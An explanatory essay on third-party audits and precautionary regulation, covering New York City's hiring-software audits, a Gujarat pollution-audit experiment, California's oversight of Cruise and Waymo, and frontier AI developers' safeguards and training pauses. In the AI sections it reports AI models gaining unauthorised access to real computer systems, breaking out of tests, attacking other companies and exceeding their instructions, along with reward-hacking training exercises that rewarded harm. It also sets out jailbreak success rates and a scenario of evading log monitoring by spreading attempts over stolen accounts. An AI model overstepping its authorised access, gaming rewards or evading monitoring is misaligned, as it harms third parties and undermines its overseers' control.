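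Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad result. The fine for using unaudited software is $1,500 a day, which the researchers calculated would total at most $547,500 a year, and the city might never notice the violation. A published ratio of 0.70 could help rejected applicants or a federal agency bring a much more expensive case. The researchers' findings are consistent with employers withholding bad results for this reason, but don't prove it. If they are, the published audits make hiring software look fairer than it is.

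They suggest that the law should cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, no matter how much weight the employer says it gives the result. Employers would also have to send their reports to a single public repository. Together, these changes would make a missing report much easier to interpret.

### One violation or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper.

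The city had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits and so gains from strict enforcement. The potential violations are unproven, and one company may account for several, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The city's reviewers had not used their own department's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

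The 32 companies were also an unusually favourable group, because researchers had found that they had published an audit. The comparison therefore shows how much the city missed in public reports, but doesn't estimate violations among companies that published nothing.

Applicants who wanted to complain had trouble reaching the department. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of those calls never got through to the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had received very few complaints, but given these obstacles, that was weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

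The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to look for them. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train its staff, track complaints properly, check that companies renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the software where appropriate. But it declined to look routinely for violations that no one had complained about, or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had found. This matters because applicants who don't know that software rejected them won't know to complain.

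The city has since ordered a study and a public report on how automated employment tools affect employees, through *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026). Illinois has gone further. Amendments to its human rights law that took effect in January 2026 require employers to give notice of AI and prohibit its discriminatory use in employment decisions, according to a briefing from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). New York City's audit law also requires notice, but it does not itself stop an employer from using software that did badly in its audit.

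### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Better enforcement might catch more faulty audits, but it would not remove an auditor's reason to please the client who hired her. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which tested what happens when someone other than the client chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat had required certain factories to commission yearly pollution audits since 1996. Auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, take samples of air and waste water, and report the readings to the regulator. Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Many audits cost less than the laboratory work they were supposed to include, so some auditors probably did not take all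 the samples.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half under new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A common pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
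| Re-checks | No routine re-checks | Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings matched the re-checks |

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked a sample of factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories' readings for soot and other airborne particles were over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. Auditors had placed almost three-quarters of the readings just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance.

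Under the new rules, the rate of false reports fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the client had not hired them, so the change did not happen simply because only better auditors signed up.

The factories then became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at factories under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The improvement was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The size of the estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

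The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened to close factories or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Once the regulator could expect accurate reports, the worst polluters had the most to fear, while those slightly over the limit had little reason to spend money to get under it.

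The researchers changed several things at once, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not test the bonus separately in its own random group. They expected the changes to depend on one another. An auditor on a flat fee still has a reason to be lenient if the factory can choose its auditor, and she can collect a higher fee without doing the work if nobody checks her readings.

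They tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300. They also warned that the effect might fade over a longer period, for example if auditors and the engineers began to collude.

### What should carry over to AI

The conflict of interest that the experiment addressed also exists in New York. Duflo and colleagues believe it exists in every market for third-party audits. They think their findings probably matter beyond pollution, but caution that the results may not apply elsewhere. The city could assign auditors at random, pay them from a levy on employers that use hiring software, and have a second auditor repeat one audit in five. Re-checks would suit the impact ratio because two competent auditors with the same records should get the same number. The second auditor would need access to the employer's full records, just as the engineers in Gujarat took their own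 samples. If she had only the data in the first audit, she could catch an arithmetic error but not the omission of a bad year.

Honest audits would probably improve hiring in New York less than they reduced pollution in Gujarat, because the city does not punish employers for a bad ratio. They could also lead more employers to hide their results. In Gujarat, factories under the new rules were about as likely to submit a report as the others, but a factory that submitted nothing risked closure. Even so, about three in ten did not submit one in a given year. If New York copied the payment system, it would also need to find and penalise employers that did not publish their results.

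Random assignment, payment from a common pool and re-checks are harder to apply to frontier models. Pollution has agreed units, legal limits and standard instruments, so an auditor whose readings are consistently too low is probably careless or dishonest. AI testers have no equally settled measure of danger. If two teams each tried a thousand times to get around Tidemark's refusals, one might succeed 4 times and the other 40 because the second team was more skilled, not because either had lied. If a regulator paid each team according to how closely its results matched the other's, both might stick to familiar tests and miss the unusual attacks that matter most.

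Random assignment also requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all trained to take the same kinds of samples. Far fewer people can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and they may need months to learn how a developer works. For complex work such as financial audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor to a client for more than a year. This might suit AI companies too.

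Testers could be paid from a common pool even without an agreed measure of danger. They would then no longer fear losing the developer's next contract, even if experts still disagreed about their findings. Unannounced checks could also help in a limited way. Factories in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming and could run their filters that day, but the engineers came without warning. An AI assessor could similarly open an ordinary customer account and repeat some of her tests to see whether the public is using the same model the developer gave her.

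## Driverless taxis in California

With driverless taxis, a regulator can measure the harm from wrongful approval and wrongful refusal in the same unit, people injured or killed. If the car drives better than people do, refusing it also leads to deaths. California has allowed paid driverless rides since 2022. Its regulators have since suspended one company, Cruise, and restricted another, Waymo, which has published more crash data than almost any other developer of AI.

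### Permits from two agencies

A driverless taxi company in California needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry paying passengers.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes how the DMV grants permits in stages. A company first tests its vehicles with a safety driver behind the wheel, then without one, and then applies for commercial deployment. It must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

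The mileage minimum proves little by itself. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo started have about four crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles, so an average driver would have about a two-in-three chance of covering 100,000 miles without one. The safety case therefore matters more. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), it must address at least 14 areas, and the DMV may bring in outside experts to help judge it. Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must find that the company has tested enough to show its system poses no "unreasonable risk". The company bears the burden of proof, but the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", so the DMV decides how much safety is enough.

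The CPUC also expanded its permits gradually. Its *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) let Cruise charge for driverless rides on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. In August 2023, it let both Cruise and Waymo charge fares in the city at any hour (CPUC, 2023). The city had asked the CPUC to make the cars meet safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

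These stages apply the idea of learning through limited use. They work only if the regulator finds out what happens in each stage, and in 2023 it relied mostly on the company for that information.

### What Cruise told its regulators

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran her over. It stopped, then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The human driver fled.

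Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the taxi's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. The software also failed to recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. The taxi could have moved as far as 100 feet, according to the programmer Dan Luu, who published notes on the investigation. It stopped sooner because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a sensor failure.

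By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Some briefed officials that day, including staff of the DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed the whole incident and let it "speak for itself", and they did not mention the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably stopped officials from seeing the whole video clearly. That afternoon, staff from the city's police, fire and transport agencies watched it without interruption, noticed the dragging and asked about it.

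NHTSA received the full video the same day, but Cruise's written report, which had to describe what happened after the crash, left out the dragging. So did a second report ten days after the crash. The paralegal who filed it had checked for updates, but nobody had told them to add the missing facts. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and got the full video on 13 October, and the CPUC got it on 19 October. Cruise employees maintained that the CPUC had earlier declined an offer of the video, but the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) states that the company withheld a full account for 15 days.

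Cruise then hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. They concluded that the evidence did not establish any intention to mislead regulators in the briefings, and blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude and a fixation on correcting news stories that said the taxi had caused the accident. The lawyers criticised Cruise severely, although Cruise was paying them. But they did not interview the regulators, who disagreed with Cruise about what the video had shown, and they had no mandate to judge whether the cars were safe.

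Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. The charge concerned the written report, not the briefings.

A gatekeeper who depends on the developer's account can thus be misled even if nobody lies. The city officials found out because they saw the recording and could ask questions about it. A regulator could require companies to hand over such recordings within hours of a serious crash. The regulator also needs sources that the company does not control. Since July 2026, California police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours.

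### Suspension and the end of the service

On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial deployment. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives as grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. To return, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems. Cruise also lost its permission from the CPUC to carry passengers without a driver, because that permission depended on the DMV permit.

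The DMV acted partly as a precaution. It wrote that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when they hit a pedestrian, and it did not wait for a second case. According to Luu's notes, this was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than 5 million miles. A single crash can be strong evidence of a fault even if it is weak evidence about the crash rate, and the rest of the fleet used the same software. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct the fault.

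Several authorities also penalised Cruise for what it had left out.

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC | $112,500 | 15 days without a full account |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 and a three-year agreement to improve, with prosecution if it failed | A false report to NHTSA |

Claims Journal (2024) reported that the CPUC fined Cruise the maximum, $7,500 a day. According to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024), the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation. Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million, almost four times the three penalties combined. NHTSA said Cruise had amended four other crash reports to add detail, so the omission was not an isolated one.

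Losing the permits hurt the business far more than the fines did. Cruise took its cars off the road nationwide, and its chief executive and other leaders left. In 2024 its majority owner, General Motors, abandoned the taxi service.

### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

Cruise's case shows what can go wrong when a regulator approves a car too soon. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research organisation, estimated the harm from approving cars too late. They compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

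Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios because nobody knew how quickly driverless cars would improve or how many people would use them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that allowing the cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years, and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, compared with waiting. The early policy saved more lives in nearly all the short-term scenarios and every long-term one.

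The most important assumption is that driverless cars improve through use. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* explains that deploying them sooner lets them improve more quickly. Suppose 40,000 people die on the roads each year and driverless cars take over a quarter of the driving. If the cars are 10% safer, they save 1,000 lives a year, but if they are 90% safer, they save 9,000, so most of the benefit comes from later improvement. If progress requires public use, a strict policy delays these better cars, and the losses continue for years. The policy loses lives only until the cars are good enough to deploy if companies can make the same progress with simulators and test tracks.

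The early policy also depends on the public tolerating many deaths. In the same example, cars that are 10% safer would still kill 9,000 people a year. One crash that injured a pedestrian was enough to stop Cruise. If similar crashes led to bans, the cars might improve more slowly under a permissive policy than under a cautious one.

Kalra and Groves wrote when driverless taxis were still being tested, and companies have since taken a path between their policies. Waymo has run a small fleet in selected cities, with 4,488 cars by November 2026, and companies have not sold millions of cars that were only slightly safer than human drivers. Waymo's cars appear to have become much more than 10% safer than human drivers while the fleet was still small. This supports the idea that cars can learn through use, but suggests that a little use may be enough for much of the learning. Because the fleet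 has been small, driverless cars have so far saved only a tiny share of the lives in RAND's projections.

### Waymo's crash record

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two large comparisons with human drivers published by Waymo's own researchers. Other researchers worked with Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, published a separate study in July 2026.

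| Analysis | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Difference for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo researchers, 2024 | 7.1 million | Human crash rates from earlier research | 80% fewer injury crashes, 55% fewer police-reported crashes |
| Waymo researchers, 2025 | 56.7 million | Human crash rates for 11 types of crash | 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer with injured pedestrians |
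| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Claims against human drivers | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| Waymo's update to June 2026 | Over 270 million | Average human drivers in the same areas | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer serious ones |
| IIHS, 2026 | About 50 million | 222 billion human miles in the same places and years | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |

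The Swiss Re study counted liability claims, in which someone demands payment for damage or injury, whereas Waymo's crash counts include every crash, whoever was at fault. It compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers in the same postal areas. Waymo could have done better simply because its cars are new, so Swiss Re also compared them with recent human-driven cars that have modern driver assistance. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injury, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Both reductions were statistically significant.

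IIHS found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Over 50 million miles, those rates amount to about 64 crashes for Waymo and 203 for human drivers. Allowing only for chance in Waymo's count, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 60% to 76%. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). It was higher than the human rate in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo has driven much less in Austin, so a few crashes might explain the higher rate.

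The most serious crashes are the hardest to compare. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. The confidence interval for this 95% reduction is roughly 85% to 99%, again allowing only for chance in Waymo's count. This is good evidence of a large benefit if the human benchmark is right.

Deaths are still too rare to provide a reliable comparison between Waymo and human drivers on their own. Americans drive a little over three trillion miles a year, and about 40,000 people die in crashes, or one for every 80 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have caused three or four deaths in the 270 million miles Waymo has covered, so one death more or fewer would change the comparison by more than a quarter. That estimate is probably too high for city streets, where people drive more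 slowly.

Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and Waymo has said that its human benchmark is for surface streets. A low crash rate in these figures therefore does not establish that the cars are safe on freeways, where Waymo had its main trouble with regulators in 2026.

### Recalls and a ban from the freeways

Waymo's first widely reported problem of this period was that its taxis in Atlanta and Austin drove past school buses with flashing red lights, for which American drivers must stop. In December 2025 the company issued a recall that updated the software in 3,067 vehicles. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. Waymo had reported no collisions.

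The freeway problem also returned after a recall. In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 taxis that might enter closed construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). On 5 November, three of its taxis drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Six days later, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. Later that month, it recalled all 4,488 vehicles twice on the same day, once over closed freeway lanes and once because they did not stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important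 Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes, so these faults would not have appeared in crash statistics. But a taxi that drives into a work zone at speed could kill several people. The DMV therefore had good reason to act before a crash.

It also had good reason not to take Waymo off the road entirely. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 270 million miles than human drivers would have had, or about three fewer per million. By early 2026 it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, and a little over half of its total mileage has been in California. At that rate, if average human drivers had taken over all its California trips, there would have been about seven more injury crashes a week. The freeway ban avoids most of that increase because the taxis can still use other streets. The DMV's 2026 rules authorise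 targeted limits like this, including on speed, location and fleet size.

### Whether an insurer makes a study independent

The developer helped to write the Swiss Re research, so it is not a third-party assessment. Two of the six people who wrote the first joint study, Tilia Gode and Trent Victor, also wrote Waymo's own study of 56.7 million miles, as the references in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) show. The research has undergone peer review, which can catch errors in the method but does not change who chose the question and supplied the mileage.

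An insurer is still a useful partner because it loses money if it underestimates how often a car will cause damage and charges too little. But it may also hope to do business with driverless taxi companies, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The strongest feature of the research is its claims data, because people who have lost money or been hurt have their own reasons to file a claim and Waymo can't stop them.

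The IIHS study is closer to independent, and it broadly supports Waymo's claim that its cars crash less often than human drivers. It also prominently reported the bad result in Austin. But Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that driverless crash data is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

Outside researchers also depend on companies for much of that data. Waymo's researchers counted crashes using reports that developers must file with NHTSA, and Cruise left the dragging out of its report to the same system. Cruise did report the crash, so a count would have been right, but anyone studying how its cars behaved after a collision would have been misled. A regulator could reduce this risk with random checks like those the engineers made in Gujarat, comparing the company's reports on randomly chosen crashes with its recordings,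 police files and insurance claims.

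## Anthropic's precautionary safeguards and delayed releases

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards because it could not tell whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. It was following rules it had written for itself. Unlike Waymo and Cruise, which needed permits from California before they could carry passengers without a driver, Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to release the model.

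### The "cannot rule out" standard

Anthropic published the first version of its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. They centre on capability thresholds, levels of ability that make a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection. A model reaches one of these thresholds if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Before Opus 4, Anthropic had released all its models under a baseline set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2. A model that reaches the weapons threshold needs a stricter set, ASL-3.

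Nobody can directly test whether a model can help novices build weapons, since that would mean letting them try. Testers rely on substitutes such as exam questions and written plans, and the results often leave room for doubt. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company must apply ASL-3 if a model has reached the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it.

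In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan says the company was not claiming to know that Opus 4 was risky, but "we can't rule it out". He was worried that the model might help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon than they otherwise could.

Anthropic's system card for the model, the technical report published at its release, describes one reason for the doubt. In one trial, small groups of people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. The result is imprecise because the groups were small, and a good plan does not show that its author could carry it out. But the trial made it hard for Anthropic to argue that the model was far below the threshold.

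Anthropic added classifiers to prevent misuse and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. The classifiers are separate AI filters that read requests and answers as they pass and block a narrow range of dangerous material. One of the security controls limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which gives the security team a chance to notice.

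These measures have drawbacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that an earlier version of the filters refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%, while cutting the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Some of the people refused will be biologists with legitimate questions. These drawbacks are small compared with the benefit of making a biological attack less likely, so a supporter of the weak version of the precautionary principle could accept them too.

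The burden of proof is closer to the strong version of the precautionary principle. Anthropic has to show that a model is well below the threshold, and if it can't, it treats the model as dangerous. The consequence is much milder, because the company adds safeguards and releases the model anyway. It can remove the safeguards if later tests are reassuring.

Anthropic decides for itself how far below the threshold a model must be, and it can rewrite the policy. In the 2023 version, it promised to define the tests for the next level, ASL-4, before training any model at ASL-3. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the company for abandoning that promise. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had technically broken it, since the company was only treating Opus 4 as if it had reached ASL-3. Under the "cannot rule out"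 standard, safeguards apply early, but a company can also put off duties that depend on a firm finding.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate software for users. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) treats the product as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described its decision as precautionary.

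A year later, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, had reached "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, as OpenAI had warned it might. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

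### A promise dropped and a model withheld

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes a more drastic measure than safeguards, in which developers set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards are inadequate. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to halt. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace", as Shapero (2026) reports in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. Kaplan said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Anthropic still wanted governments to act but said they had been slower than it expected.

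Anthropic kept the option of withholding a model and used it within two months. In April it announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. gentic.news' *Anthropic Delays Mythos Preview, Offers Early Access to Defenders* reports that it offered early access to "defenders" instead. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers had a similar model.

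Some people suspected hype, since a company gains attention by calling its product too dangerous to sell. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence was less clear on whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

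Epoch AI confirmed the more worrying of the two abilities. A defender who learns of a flaw can repair it without writing an attack, but a criminal needs an attack that works. The review therefore supports Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, although it gives less support to the idea that defenders would find many more flaws with it. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, other developers would probably have something comparable by about November, so the restriction could give defenders a head start of only a few months.

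On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Approved partners could use another model, Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards. The more permissive regulator chose a similar arrangement for Tidemark, with wider access for customers whose identity the company had checked. On 12 June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

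Restricting customer access did not remove the danger during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, reported in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Testers had switched off the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and an outside company had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Precautions that begin at public release would not have covered any of these incidents.

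### Pauses in training

After the summer's incidents, both companies began to hold back training as well as releases.

| When in 2026 | Company | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | Anthropic | General release of a model of the Mythos class | Its hacking ability |
| Summer | OpenAI | Some training, for two weeks | Its models had broken out of a test and hacked another company |
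| Summer | Anthropic | Some higher-risk training, for several weeks | Its models had gained access to real systems during tests |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Its agents had exceeded their instructions |
| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" |
| November to January | Anthropic | Training of its next model, for at least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

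Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, links OpenAI's first pause to a July incident in which its models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Anthropic suspected that flawed exercises, which a model could pass by cheating, had made its models more willing to do harm to complete a task. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some exercises stayed out of use until a person could review them.

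*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's second pause came after it disclosed that agents had, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation. GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

Most of these pauses came after something had gone wrong. A supporter of the precautionary principle would want companies to act earlier, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who welcomed the summer pauses but asked the companies to act "proactively" next time.

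Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive, arguing that pacing means developers give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether or not anyone requires it. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her argument, notes that the public has no assurance that developers will do so.

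### Safety cases

OpenAI has tried to make its decisions more systematic by adopting safety cases, the structured arguments that California also requires from driverless taxi companies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses how developers of frontier models might use safety cases.

Suppose the company that makes Tidemark wrote a safety case. It would first claim that selling Tidemark to verified hospitals will not lead to a serious attack, then support this with narrower claims. Tidemark's refusals failed four times in a thousand attempts, so an attacker would need about 250 attempts on average to get past them. The company might argue that its staff would notice the attacker in the logs before then. A reviewer could ask what would happen if she spread her attempts over many stolen accounts. If the company had no good answer, it would have to improve its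 monitoring or give up that part of the argument.

Tests against a capability threshold check whether a model could do something dangerous. If it clearly could, as OpenAI found with Astra, the developer has to explain why its safeguards will hold. A safety case requires the developer to set out that explanation in full, so that other people can look for gaps.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new abilities emerge as models improve. Under the procedures in its *Managing frontier AI risk*, it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use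 by staff, and another before release. The people who want to go ahead bear the burden of proof. OpenAI runs these reviews itself, whereas in California the Department of Motor Vehicles judges a taxi company's safety case.

### What a six-week delay achieves

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the last of the delays in the table. The company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a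 few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says this estimate is probably slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic has delayed one training run while its other research continues.

The group expects more from a second measure. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. If Anthropic continued this while AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants lawmakers to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay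 ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day rule would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Anthropic is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when it ought to stop.

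These estimates measure how much time the delay gives the rest of the world, not what Anthropic does with its own six weeks. If the company uses them to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day they would have without it. In the economists' terms, waiting is valuable because of what people learn or fix in the meantime, and outsiders cannot tell from the announcement how much that will be. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

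### Who can hold a company to its threshold

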